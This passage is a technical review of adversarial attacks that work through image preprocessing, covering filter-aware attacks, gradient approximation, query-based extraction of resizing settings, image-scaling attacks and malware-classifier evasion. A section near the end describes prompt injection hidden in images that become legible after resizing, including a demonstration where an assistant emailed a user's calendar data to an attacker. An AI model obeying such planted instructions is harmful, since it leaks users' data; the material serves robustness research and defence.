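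Rounding has no finite gain, because an arbitrarily small change can push a value across a rounding threshold and become a full step. For example, rounding to whole numbers takes 100.49 to 100 and 100.51 to 101, so a change of 0.02 becomes a change of 1. Other small changes disappear. Rounding still adds at most one step to the size of any change, which gives a usable limit.

The way the budget measures size also affects the order. Under an ℓ0 budget, which counts changed values, even averaging breaks the nesting, because changing one captured value alters three values after the three-point average, and a filtered-data attacker who may change only one cannot reproduce that. Under an ℓ2 budget, shrinking an image by averaging 2-by-2 blocks at least halves the length of any perturbation, so equal budgets favour the filtered-data attacker. Other resizing methods, instead of smoothing a perturbation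 out, can let it turn one picture into another. *Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) traces these image-scaling attacks to the interplay of downsampling and convolution.

### When a test on filtered data gives an upper bound

Researchers often attack the model's input directly and treat the result as the worst that any attacker could do. For a captured-data attacker with budget ε and the same goal, this is justified under three conditions:

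- The test starts from filtered images, P(x), because filtering also changes the clean image and may move it closer to a wrong answer.
- The test's budget covers everything the attacker's change can become after preprocessing. A budget of Lε in the same norm is enough.
- The test finds the worst perturbation within that budget, or proves a limit on what it can do.

Ordinary attack experiments do not meet the third condition. PGD searches for a harmful perturbation and may miss one, so its success rate is a lower bound on what a filtered-data attacker could achieve. An attacker who perturbs the input before the filter could in principle do better than one who perturbs it afterward, if the first uses a better search. Brau and colleagues note more generally that testing known attacks gives no guarantee about untested perturbations.

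A certificate is a proof that no change below a certain size alters the model's answer. In *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders*, Zeng, Su and Huang (2021) split a network in two, certify a radius R at the input of the second part, and divide R by the gain L of the first part to get a certified radius for the original input. If the first part is preprocessing, the same proof covers changes to captured data smaller than R/L. A model with a certified radius of 0.02 on filtered data is therefore safe against captured-data changes below 0.02 if the preprocessing is the three-point average, which has a gain of 1, but only below 0.01 if it is the contrast stretch, which has a gain of 2.

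Such a guarantee is usually pessimistic. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of bound to whole networks and points out that not every output change within Lε is attainable. In the worked example, the bound is 12ε, twice the largest change the captured-data attacker can achieve.

If the example model changes its answer once the score rises by 8ε, the filtered-data attacker can succeed but the captured-data attacker cannot, because the average limits the rise to 6ε. With the contrast stretch and a threshold of 20ε, only the captured-data attacker can succeed, so someone who tested the model on filtered data with budget ε would wrongly conclude that it is safe.

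Pre-capture attacks are harder to cover because their natural limits are the size and position of an object. A white sticker on a red sign can change some colour values by most of their range, far more than a budget of 8/255 allows. An ℓ∞ budget large enough to include the sticker would let the filtered-data attacker replace the whole image, so the resulting bound would be valid but too loose to be useful. A better test lets the attacker write any values inside the area the sticker covers, widened by as many pixels as lens blur and filtering can spread it. This test can still miss changes elsewhere in the image if the camera adjusts its exposure or white balance in response to the sticker.

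## The traffic-sign experiments on filtered and unfiltered attacks

*FAdeML*, the 2018 paper that introduced the three threat models, also compared attacks on filtered and unfiltered data. Khalid and colleagues took attacks that fooled a traffic-sign classifier, placed an averaging filter between the attacker and the classifier, and recorded how the classifier's predictions changed.

### Network, attacks and filters

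The classifier was a version of VGGNet, a convolutional network, trained on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a set of road-sign photographs in 43 classes. Khalid and colleagues defined five targeted changes, such as turning a stop sign into a 60 km/h limit, and tried to produce them with three attacks:

- **L-BFGS**, which takes its name from an optimisation algorithm, searches for the perturbation with the smallest ℓ2 length that changes the label.
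- **The fast gradient sign method (FGSM)** spends the whole budget in one step.
- **The basic iterative method (BIM)** repeats the FGSM step many times at a smaller size, much as projected gradient descent (PGD) does.

*FAdeML* gives neither the size of the perturbations nor the number of images. A companion paper from the same month, *Security for Machine Learning-based Systems* (Khalid, Hanif and colleagues, 2018), gives a hint about the size. In its experiments, an attacker "right after the camera" made the same kind of network classify a stop sign as a 60 km/h limit, using the same dataset. The FGSM attack used ε = 0.007, the value from Goodfellow and colleagues' GoogLeNet example. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is a little under two brightness steps of an 8-bit image. It is unknown whether the filter experiments used the same value.

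Both filters were local averages. One averaged each pixel with a set number of neighbours, from 4 to 64, and the other averaged it with the pixels within a set radius, from 1 to 5. Because they are linear averages, they weaken fine patterns and let smooth ones through.

To measure the effect of a filter P on an altered image x′, Khalid and colleagues compared the network's probabilities for its top five classes with and without filtering. In the notation used so far, the cost is

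cost(x′) = Σₖ₌₁⁵ [pₖ(x′) − pₖ(P(x′))],

where pₖ is the probability of the k-th class. The first term represents the filtered-data attacker, whose alteration reaches the network intact. The second represents the other two attackers.

This cost measures how much the filter changes the network's output, not whether the attack works. An ordinary photograph that the filter barely affects also has a cost near zero, so a low cost is useful to an attacker only if the network already mislabels the unfiltered image.

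### What filtering did to the attacks

All three attacks worked when the perturbations were added to data that had already been filtered. When the same perturbations were added before the filter, the network went back to the correct label, but with less confidence than before the attack. The lower confidence is unsurprising, because averaging shrinks most perturbations without removing them and also blurs the sign.

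L-BFGS attacks are fragile because they look for the smallest change that moves an image across the boundary between two labels, so weakening that change even slightly can move the image back. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) measured this with a similar attack by Carlini and Wagner, which also keeps the ℓ2 length of the change small. On handwritten digits, a 3-by-3 averaging filter restored the correct label for 80% of the altered images. An attacker who did not account for the filter had to make the distortion three times as large to be sure the attack would survive it.

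In the traffic-sign experiment, accuracy under attack rose as the smoothing filter averaged more neighbouring pixels, up to about 32, and then fell. Up to that point, the filter removed more of the perturbation than of the sign. More smoothing blurred away features that the network used to recognise signs, so it would have started making mistakes even without an attack.

For the second filter, *FAdeML* gives the turning point as radius 3 in one place and radius 4 in another. The discrepancy is small. A disc of radius 3 contains 28 neighbours and one of radius 4 contains 48, so the first filter's peak at 32 neighbours falls between them, closer to radius 3. These counts don't establish which radius is right. The best radius depends on how many pixels the sign occupies, so neither number is a recommendation for other systems.

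### The filter-aware attack

Khalid and colleagues then built an attack that takes the filter into account, also called FAdeML. It wraps a loop around an existing attack:

1. Choose an image and the wrong label that the network should give it.
2. Use one of the existing attacks to compute a first perturbation.
3. Give the altered image to the network twice, once directly and once through the filter, and compute the cost from the two sets of probabilities.
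4. Adjust the perturbation in light of the cost and return to step 3, until the filtered image also gets the wrong label.

In outline, the update is

x′ₜ₊₁ = x′ₜ + Δₜ,

where Δₜ is a correction to the noise that depends on the cost. Khalid and colleagues specify this correction only loosely, and someone who wanted to repeat the attack would have to make choices of their own. The cost alone can't supply the direction, because it does not reward the target label. For an averaging filter H, the standard way to fill the gap is a PGD step through the filter:

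x′ₜ₊₁ = Π(x′ₜ − α · sign(Hᵀgₜ)).

Here gₜ is the gradient of the loss for the target label, evaluated at the filtered image Hx′ₜ, and the other symbols have the same meanings as before. This version is fully specified, but it may not match what Khalid and colleagues ran.

The filter-aware images kept the wrong label after filtering, with slightly lower confidence than the original attacks achieved without a filter. In the abstract of the conference version, Khalid and colleagues describe the resulting image as having "no visual noise". But without a perturbation size, readers cannot tell whether the attack survived because it used a better pattern or a larger one.

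### The 2021 measurements

In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks*, Khalid and colleagues tested the two filters against four attacks. The first two were FGSM and its iterative version, also known as BIM. The third, the Jacobian saliency map attack (JSMA), changes as few pixels as possible by choosing those that most influence the output. The fourth was the group's own TrISec, which needs no training data and spreads its noise across the image to make it harder to see. They did not retest the filter-aware attack.

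As in 2018, filtering weakened every attack, but too much filtering made the classifier worse. According to the figure caption, top-five accuracy rose from 10% to 89% when a filter was added. These numbers are probably the extremes, since the results cover four attacks and ten filter settings.

Top-five accuracy is also a lenient measure, because it counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the network's five best guesses. If the network reads a stop sign as a 60 km/h limit and ranks "stop" second, the answer counts as correct. The 89% could therefore include many signs that the network still misread.

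At a top-five accuracy of 10%, the attacks had usually pushed the true class out of the top five. Random guessing would score about 12% if the network again had 43 classes. Misclassification requires much less, since an attack that only just crosses a decision boundary tends to leave the true class in second place. This suggests that the perturbations were fairly large, but the 2021 paper does not give their size in its account of the experiment.

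### Position and knowledge changed together

Khalid and colleagues used the same digital images to evaluate both the attacker who alters the scene before capture and the attacker who alters captured data. They did not photograph any altered signs, so the experiment provides no evidence about how the two attackers differ. A pattern on a real sign might have failed before it reached the filter.

The comparison between filtered and unfiltered data is more informative, but it doesn't separate two reasons the three original attacks failed when the filter was present. Filtering limits what any attacker can do, and these attacks had also computed their perturbations for a network without a filter.

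The earlier six-pixel example shows how much the second cause can matter. An attacker who ignored the averaging filter went from a gain of 12ε to a loss of 4ε, while one who accounted for it could still gain 6ε. Of that 16ε drop, 10ε came from using the wrong pattern and 6ε from the filter itself.

A fair test would give a filter-aware attacker and a filter-ignorant attacker the same budget before the filter, and compare both with an attacker who acts after it. *FAdeML* includes all three attackers but does not report their budgets. It also contradicts itself on whether BIM accounts for preprocessing. BIM's failure when its images pass through the filter is evidence against filter-aware attacks only if BIM did account for preprocessing.

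The experiments covered only five targeted changes, one type of network and one dataset. The results indicate that averaging can defeat attacks that ignore it, and that an attacker who allows for it can succeed in at least some cases, but they do not establish how often either happens.

### The claim to be first

Earlier work had already accounted for preprocessing filters when Khalid and colleagues presented FAdeML as the first attack to do so. *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics* (2016) reported that a 3-by-3 average filter restored most altered images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* defeated that filter in May 2017, a year and a half before *FAdeML*.

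The method took one line. Averaging each 3-by-3 block is the same as adding one more convolutional layer to the front of the network, so the attack simply targets

F′(x) = F(blur(x))

in place of the original network F. The mean distortion needed to fool F′ was no greater than the distortion needed to fool F. This is the measurement that *FAdeML* lacks. Compared with the threefold increase for an attacker who ignored the blur, it suggests that on these images nearly all of the filter's apparent protection came from the attacker's ignorance.

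By the time *FAdeML* appeared, other attacks could already handle more than a single fixed filter. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced expectation over transformation (EOT), which maximises the average log-probability of the target label over a distribution of transformations, such as changes of viewpoint. A fixed averaging filter is the special case of a distribution with one transformation. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) applied the idea to a network that labels every pixel of an image. Averaging the gradient over ten random samples was enough to cancel the protection from randomised transformations. That paper made its own claim to be first, for transformations that are both random and non-differentiable.

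In February 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* combined EOT with approximate gradients to circumvent two harder defences. One dropped random pixels and reconstructed them, and the other rebuilt the image from patches of clean pictures. A local average is easier to attack because its gradient is exact and takes almost no compute. *FAdeML* added the link between filter-aware attacks and the attacker's position on the input path.

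### Tests on newer models

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the 2018 or 2021 experiment, or a test of FAdeML on a current model. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 put filters in front of newer models, but mostly against attacks designed without accounting for the filter.

Their results range from almost complete recovery to almost none. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) attacked DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, using PGD with a budget of 3/255. The attack reduced its accuracy on a set of everyday photographs from 94.89% to zero, and Gaussian blur, a weighted average that favours nearby pixels, restored it to 88.60%. Blurring alone reduced accuracy on clean images to 90.83%, so the attack accounted for only about two points of the remaining loss.

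Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026), in *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, found blurring much less effective. They applied FGSM to 500 images that three networks had all classified correctly. At the smallest perturbation, Gaussian blur restored the correct label for 29% of the altered images on ResNet50, a widely used network, and for 18% on MobileNetV2, which is designed for small devices. On EfficientNetB0, it restored fewer than 1%. Rounding to 4 bits was the best of the six filters, recovering 52% on ResNet50.

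Mukta and colleagues attribute the differences to the networks' architecture, but three networks are too few to show that. The EfficientNetB0 figures are also doubtful, because the measured image quality for that network was the same, and very poor, at every perturbation size. Mukta and colleagues attribute this to internal scaling. On ResNet50, recovery rose with the strength of the blur, peaked, and then fell, which is similar to the 2018 results.

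In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested stop-sign detection with the object detector YOLOv8. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, raised mean average precision under FGSM from 72.65% to 85.49%. It barely helped against RP2, an attack that optimises sticker-like patterns to work across changes in viewpoint and lighting (88.97% to 89.54%). These attacks were probably far from the worst case, since random noise did slightly more damage than FGSM, and a normally stronger version of PGD did hardly any.

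*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) used the same German dataset as *FAdeML* but a very different perturbation. It simulated infrared light falling on a sign in blocks of 2 by 2 pixels, which covered three quarters of a 32-by-32 image. The attack succeeded on 95.16% of images without a filter and on 61.77% after local median smoothing. These coarse blocks are harder to smooth away than pixel-level noise. The paper also tested its attack on real signs with real cameras, which *FAdeML* did not, but it measured the smoothing defence only on simulated images. The effect of a filter on the same attack before and after capture has therefore not yet been measured.

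Large reductions in attack success need the same caution as the 2018 results. *MissClick* (2026) attacks models that decide where to click on a screen, and mild blur or JPEG compression cut the success of its targeted attacks to below 5%. The paper states that this does not establish robustness against an attack optimised through the preprocessing.

Attackers who prepare for transformations do better. Belousov and colleagues also used an attack that averages its gradients over copies of the image that are randomly resized, rotated or otherwise altered. This attack had no specific knowledge of the blur, but it reduced the blurred system's accuracy to 69.72%, compared with 88.60% under PGD and 90.83% on clean images. Their "informed" attacker reduced it slightly further, to 67.37%. That attacker modelled a different defence, dithering, so no attack in this experiment computed gradients through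 the blur.

*ARB4WM* (2026) did compare the two kinds of attacker, on models that predict how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. JPEG compression and median filtering recovered the most performance when the attacker ignored them, but lost much of that benefit when the attacker took them into account. Adding random noise to the input lost less of its benefit. The paper attributes this to an attacker's ability to model a fixed, structured transformation, an explanation that applies equally to the averaging filters of 2018.

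## Attacking through known and unknown preprocessing

An attacker who can change data only before preprocessing has to predict what P will do to the change. If the attacker knows P and can compute its gradient, they can treat P as extra layers at the front of the network and run standard PGD through the whole stack, as researchers did with an averaging filter in 2017. The attack gets harder when P contains a step with no useful gradient, or when the attacker doesn't know what P is.

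### Steps with no useful gradient

In the simplest example, P rounds a pixel to the nearest tenth and the model's score is twice the result. Pixel values of 0.42, 0.43 and 0.44 all become 0.4, so the score stays the same and its derivative is zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, even though raising the pixel to 0.46 would increase the score by 0.2.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner solved this problem in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* with the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). On the forward pass, the attacker runs the real P, so the model receives exactly what it would receive in use. On the backward pass, which computes the gradient, the attacker replaces P with a smooth function that behaves similarly. If P changes images only slightly, the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, will often do. With L(z) for the loss when the model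 receives z, the estimate is

∇ₓ L(P(x)) ≈ ∇_z L(z), evaluated at z = P(x).

In the rounding example, the same substitution gives the score a derivative of 2 instead of zero, so the attacker keeps raising the pixel until it crosses 0.45. Each step uses a slightly wrong gradient, so the attack often needs more steps. The attack also needs the real P on the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute on both the forward and backward passes, the attack became many times weaker against one defence and failed against another.

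Some preprocessing steps need a closer substitute than the identity function on the backward pass. Thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A classifier of small photographs with this defence still had 50% accuracy under the designers' own attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues replaced the jumps from zero to one with ramps on the backward pass and reduced accuracy to 1% with about half that budget.

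Other preprocessing defences did no better. One group proposed five transformations, including JPEG compression, rounding to fewer bits, and the two methods of rebuilding an image mentioned earlier. The best kept accuracy above 60% under the strongest attack the group tried. BPDA, combined with expectation over transformation (EOT) to handle the random steps, reduced the strongest defence's accuracy to 0% at the smallest budget the group had considered. Another defence resized and padded each image at random. Its designers had thought it computationally impossible to attack the full range of random choices, but EOT reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

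Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven depended on gradients being unusable. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

They also list signs that a defence has merely hidden its gradients, such as single-step attacks doing better than iterative ones, or random search finding adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. Chen and colleagues' stop-sign tests, described earlier, showed similar signs.

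### When the identity is a poor substitute

The earlier six-pixel averaging filter shows how the identity approximation can fail. An attacker who replaces the filter with the identity on the backward pass computes the same counterproductive pattern as one who ignores the filter. Running the real filter on the forward pass doesn't help, because a linear score has the same gradient everywhere. The filter barely changes a smooth photograph, but the attack depends on how it changes the perturbation.

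*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares how much different preprocessing steps change clean images. Averaging, Gaussian blur and JPEG compression barely change them, and BPDA with the identity works relatively well against all three. It works much less well against diffusion purifiers, which noticeably alter even clean images. These purifiers add noise to an image and then use a generative model to remove it, which is meant to remove the attacker's perturbation too.

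A purifier that survives BPDA may still be vulnerable to attacks that use exact gradients, because BPDA only approximates them. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) describes purification as particularly susceptible to attackers who compute accurate gradients, though doing so takes a lot of memory. In audio, *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) tests a diffusion-based defence using BPDA with the identity as the approximation, because exact gradients are so computationally demanding. Passing that test is weaker evidence of robustness than passing one with exact gradients.

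JPEG compression remains easy to attack. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) reports tests on 60 web-shop pages shown to AI agents, with perturbations large enough for people to notice. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker didn't know about the defence and 8.3% when the attacker used BPDA through it. With random noise as the defence instead, the corresponding accuracies were 39.6% and 12.1%.

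### Querying a system with unknown preprocessing

An outsider usually has no access to gradients and may not know what preprocessing P the system applies. Sitawarin and colleagues study an attacker who can submit any image to a complete system but sees only the label it returns. They attacked ResNet-18, a common image classifier, using up to 5,000 queries per image in most tests, and measured the mean ℓ2 length of the perturbations that fooled it. A shorter perturbation means a better attack.

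HopSkipJump, one of the attacks used, starts from an image the system already mislabels and moves it towards the original until the label is about to change. It then submits many copies with small random alterations. By checking which alterations keep the wrong label, it estimates a direction that leads deeper into the wrong class, and uses that direction to find a mislabelled image closer to the original.

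Preprocessing interferes with this search because many different inputs produce the same output, a property called invariance. Nearest-neighbour resizing, for instance, shrinks an image by copying some pixels and discarding the rest. Going from 1024 by 1024 pixels to 224 by 224 keeps 50,176 of 1,048,576 pixels, or 4.8%, so more than 95% of the pixels in each random alteration have no effect on the label. An attacker who doesn't know about the resizing can't tell which pixels matter, and the final perturbation includes both kinds.

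If the perturbation is equally strong on all pixels, its ℓ2 length is √(1,048,576/50,176) ≈ 4.57 times that of the useful part. This is close to the measured increase in mean distortion, which rose by a factor of 4.58, from 3.6 without preprocessing to 16.5 with the unknown resize.

The table gives the mean distortion of untargeted HopSkipJump attacks. Without preprocessing, the figure was 3.6.

| Preprocessing | Attacker ignores it | Attacker accounts for it |
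|---|---|---|
| Crop, 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Resize, 1024 to 224, nearest neighbour | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Resize, 1024 to 224, bicubic | 20.6 | 4.5 |
| Resize, 1024 to 224, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Compression by a neural network | 25.1 | 15.8 |

Knowing how images were resized mattered more than having a better search method. Among the attacks tested on nearest-neighbour resizing, the worst attack that accounted for the resizing needed a distortion of 5.8, while the best one that ignored it needed 16.5. In a test with another attack, QEBA, distortion levelled off after about 10,000 queries, and the attacker who ignored the preprocessing never caught up with the one who accounted for it.

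### The bypassing attack

For crops and resizes, Sitawarin and colleagues avoid the preprocessing during the search. The attacker shrinks the image to 224 by 224 before submitting it, so the system's own resize leaves it unchanged. During the search, an outsider can therefore choose the model's input as freely as a filtered-data attacker. This works only if the system accepts images of that size and if applying the preprocessing twice has the same effect as applying it once.

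The search produces a small adversarial image z′, but the attacker may need a full-size one. Recovery means finding the smallest change to the original x that makes it shrink to exactly z′. If the resize is a matrix H, the answer is

x′ = x + H⁺(z′ − Hx),

where H⁺ is the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, a generalised inverse for matrices that cannot be inverted exactly. The bracket contains the change needed in the small image, and H⁺ converts it to the shortest full-size change that produces it.

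Suppose one output pixel is the average of four input pixels and has to rise by 0.1. Raising one input by 0.4 would work, with an ℓ2 length of 0.4. The change given by H⁺ raises all four by 0.1 instead, with a length of only √(4 × 0.1²) = 0.2. Without averaging, a change of length 0.1 would be enough. This helps explain why the informed attacker still needs more distortion through bilinear resizing, which averages four pixels, than through nearest neighbour, where the new values go directly into the pixels that survive.

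The formula allows any real number as a pixel value, so an attacker may have to clip and round the result to save it as an image file. Clipping and rounding can undo part of the change.

### The biased-gradient attack

The bypassing attack does not work on rounding, because the rounded images form a grid of separate points and HopSkipJump needs to make small moves between them. For preprocessing steps like this, Sitawarin and colleagues search over full-size images but use P to choose the queries. The attacker makes a random alteration, applies P on their own computer and submits the result. The alterations that reach the model are then mostly ones that P lets through, which is the "bias" in the attack's name. The attacker uses the returned labels to estimate the gradient at the model's input, then passes that estimate back through P, using a smooth version of JPEG or rounding where necessary.

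Recovery now requires a numerical search for an image z that makes

‖z − x‖² + λ‖P(z) − z′‖²

small. The first term keeps z close to the original, and the second keeps its preprocessed version close to the adversarial image z′. The attacker looks for the smallest weight λ at which the system still gives the wrong label, which takes ten queries in most of the experiments.

Using JPEG compression as a defence made the system easier to attack for someone who knew about it. This informed attacker needed a distortion of only 1.5, compared with 3.6 when there was no preprocessing. A likely reason is that JPEG rounds the strengths of patterns within small blocks of the image, and rounding can enlarge a tiny change.

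These results come from one preprocessing step at a time, but real systems use several. Knowing the preprocessing still helped the attacker when steps were combined, but much less. For targeted QEBA attacks, knowing about nearest-neighbour resizing reduced distortion from 90.5 to 19.4. When the system resized, cropped and then rounded to 8 bits, knowing all three steps reduced distortion from 122.4 to 97.9. With JPEG instead of rounding, the reduction was from 283.1 to 153.7.

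### Working out what the preprocessing is

All this assumes that the attacker can find out what P is. Sitawarin and colleagues do this by guessing and checking. They first make an unstable pair, two almost identical images that the system labels differently:

1. Start with two images that have different labels. Submit a mixture that takes each pixel at random from one or the other, and let it replace the image whose label it shares. This roughly halves the number of pixels that differ.
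2. Repeat until only one pixel differs, then narrow the gap in that pixel's value in the same way until it is 1/255, the smallest step an 8-bit image allows.

The attacker first finds two images that sit right at the boundary between two labels and are labelled differently, which takes about 40 queries. The attacker then guesses the preprocessing and alters both images in a way that the guessed preprocessing would completely erase. If the guess is nearest-neighbour resizing to 224 pixels, for example, the attacker changes only pixels that this resize would discard. If the guess is right, the model receives the same inputs as before and the two labels still differ. If it is wrong, some of the alteration reaches the model, and at least one label will probably change because the images are so close to the boundary. A wrong guess can pass by luck, so the attacker repeats the check until the chance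 of that is below 1%.

They tried this on public models from the hosting site Hugging Face, where they could check most answers against the published settings. Identifying a typical resize, meaning one of seven common sizes and two interpolation methods, took 49 queries on average, so most of the effort went into making the unstable pair. When the size could be anything from 200 to 800 pixels, the average rose to 632 queries and varied widely. An arbitrary crop took 52 queries, and a JPEG quality setting took 70.

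The attacker needs to identify the preprocessing only once and can use the answer for every later image, each of which may need 5,000 queries of its own. Guess-and-check can only identify preprocessing that is on the attacker's list of guesses.

Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) extended extraction to vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, in *Steal the Patch Size*. These models cut an image into square patches before processing it. Hu and colleagues asked them to count the cells in coloured grids and varied the cell size. When the cell borders coincide with the patch borders, no patch contains an edge, and the model loses its best cue for counting. Claude 3.7's accuracy dropped at cell sizes that were multiples of 14 pixels, which implies 14-pixel patches.

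GPT-4o showed no such pattern at first, because it resized every image to a fixed size. Placing the grids on a larger blank canvas made the pattern appear. The researchers inferred that GPT-4o resizes images to 512 pixels and splits them into 16-pixel patches, based on the pattern's spacing and a test of which image size gave the most consistent answers. They could check their method directly only on open models such as Qwen, whose settings are public.

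The full procedure took about 48,000 queries, but a version costing $10 to $50 also showed the effect. Hu and colleagues then computed adversarial images on three public models and tested whether they transferred to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. Accounting for the resize raised targeted success from 78.5% to 86.5% on GPT-4o and from 13.5% to 18.5% on Claude 3.7. The attack that accounted for the resize also tried to make the image fail on the other company's model, so the gains can't be attributed to knowing the resize alone. Neither model is current, and a newer model's preprocessing could be harder to identify if it mixes several image sizes or crops.

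### Image-scaling attacks

An attacker who knows how a system shrinks images can hide a small picture inside a large one, so that the large picture turns into the small one when the system resizes it. The attacker may then not need to find any weakness in the model. Xiao and colleagues introduced this method in 2019, Quiring and colleagues analysed it in 2020, and *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2022) describes it.

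The recovery formula also works when z′ is an ordinary image rather than an adversarial one. Suppose the attacker sets z′ to a picture of a 60 km/h sign and x to a large photograph of a stop sign. With nearest-neighbour resizing from 1024 to 224 pixels per side, the attacker overwrites the 50,176 pixels that resizing keeps and leaves the other 998,400 unchanged. A person still sees a stop sign, perhaps with a faint regular speckle, but the model receives a clean picture of a 60 km/h sign, and even a perfectly accurate classifier will label it as one.

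The attack changes under 5% of the pixels but can change each of them by almost any amount, so a test with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 would miss it. A filtered-data attacker, who can write the small picture directly, doesn't need it.

Other resizing methods make the hidden image harder to conceal. At the same sizes, bilinear interpolation without extra smoothing reads four input pixels for each output pixel, or about 19% of the image. Bicubic interpolation reads 16, or about 77%, though a few of them have most of the weight. A method that averages all the pixels equally would force the attacker to alter the whole picture, and the hidden image would start to show.

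Quiring and colleagues proposed filtering the image before downscaling it. Their filters replace each pixel that the scaling algorithm will use with either the median of its neighbours or a random neighbour. An isolated odd pixel is rarely the median of its surroundings, so the hidden picture disappears.

Gao and colleagues got past the median filter by hiding an adversarial perturbation instead of a whole picture. Their method, designed for attackers who see only labels, draws random alterations at the model's resolution and projects them back to full size. The median filter at first slowed the search, because a median ignores extreme values. For the values 1, 2 and 3, raising the middle value to 3 raises the median to 3, but raising it further has no effect. They dealt with this by replacing the median with a weighted average on the backward pass. They note that replacing it with the identity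 function would not have exploited the resize.

They tested two filters and three detectors as defences, and their attack still benefited from the resize under all of them except the random filter. Sitawarin and colleagues later found the method about as good as their own for untargeted attacks through nearest-neighbour resizing (3.9 against 3.7) but far worse for targeted ones (112.6 against 23.5).

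### Hidden instructions for AI assistants

When the model can read, the hidden picture can contain text. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, demonstrates this with images whose instructions became legible only after an AI service had shrunk them. This is a form of prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions that someone has planted in its input.

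They demonstrated the attack on several Google products, including Gemini's web interface, its command-line tool and Google Assistant on a phone, and on Genspark, another AI service. In the command-line tool, a user uploaded a harmless-looking image, and the hidden text made the assistant email the user's calendar data to the attacker. This attack also depended on a default setting that let the assistant use connected tools without asking for confirmation.

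The researchers first had to identify each service's resizing method, so they submitted test patterns such as checkerboards and concentric circles. For bicubic resizing, they chose pictures with large dark areas and adjusted the pixels that the resizing weights most heavily. When the picture was shrunk, the background turned red while the letters stayed black. Trail of Bits gives no success rates, so these demonstrations show that the attack is possible but not how reliable it is. *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems*, a 2025 Black Hat Europe talk on the same attack, lists audio transformations and dithering as further routes.

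Zeeshan and Satti (2025), in *Chameleon*, adjusted such images automatically based on Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers. Their success rates are too uncertain to rely on, because they report 87% and 91% for two search methods but 84.5% in their abstract, and they used only 20 images and one model.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) reported more modest results from a larger test in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*. They used an image generator to work words into the light and dark areas of textured scenes such as foliage or woven fabric. An attack counted as successful if a model could not read the words at 512 by 512 pixels but could read them after the image was shrunk. The attacker did not need to know how the target system resized images.

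At 64 by 64 pixels, the attack succeeded in 58.75% of cases, averaged over four commercial models. Success fell to 17.68% at 128 pixels, 6.85% at 224 and 5.60% at 336. The 64-pixel setting is a stress test, and Zhao and colleagues do not assume that deployed systems shrink images that far. If GPT-4o resizes images to 512 pixels, as Hu and colleagues inferred, it would receive these images at the size at which the words are supposed to stay hidden.

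A model may also read an instruction without obeying it. In tests with web-browsing agents, the images raised the share of cases in which GPT-4o noticed the hidden text from 12.67% to 30.33%, but it took an action the attacker wanted in only 3.67% of cases, compared with 1.67% for the baseline images. Gemini 3 Flash took such an action in 4.00% of cases, up from 2.33%.

In a separate test on an open model, ordinary filters barely changed the attack's success rate, which was 68% without a defence and between 67% and 69% with a median filter, Gaussian blur, JPEG compression or a different resize. The words are broad patterns that have to survive heavy shrinking, so they stay readable after a filter removes fine detail.

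### What secrecy buys

If a typical resize takes 49 queries to identify, keeping it secret offers little protection. Google's file classifier Magika is a test case for preprocessing that is better hidden. Gmail uses Magika to decide which specialised malware scanner should examine an attachment. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. In a three-megabyte file, that is about 0.05% of the contents, and the rest does not affect the classification.

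Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, found that Gmail was using the same Magika parameters that Google had released as open source, which gave any attacker white-box knowledge. Changing 13 bytes was enough to fool Magika about 90% of the time, and the files still worked. They also got a malicious PDF through Gmail, though they had to remove its file extension to avoid other checks.

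They then looked for changes that would make attacks computed on the released model less likely to work on the deployed one. Retraining from a different random start cut success at 10 bytes from 90% to 35%, but attacks computed on several such models at once recovered much of the loss. Next, they shifted the three segments used in preprocessing by up to a few hundred bytes and varied their lengths. The attacker did not know the new positions, and attacks computed on a single substitute model transferred much less often.

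This protection failed against an attacker with enough computing power. Nasr and colleagues trained up to 4,096 substitute models with different segment positions and looked for changes that fooled them together, which raised the success rate on the hidden model above 90%. An attacker could train fewer substitutes by submitting test files with shifted contents and narrowing down the positions from the answers.

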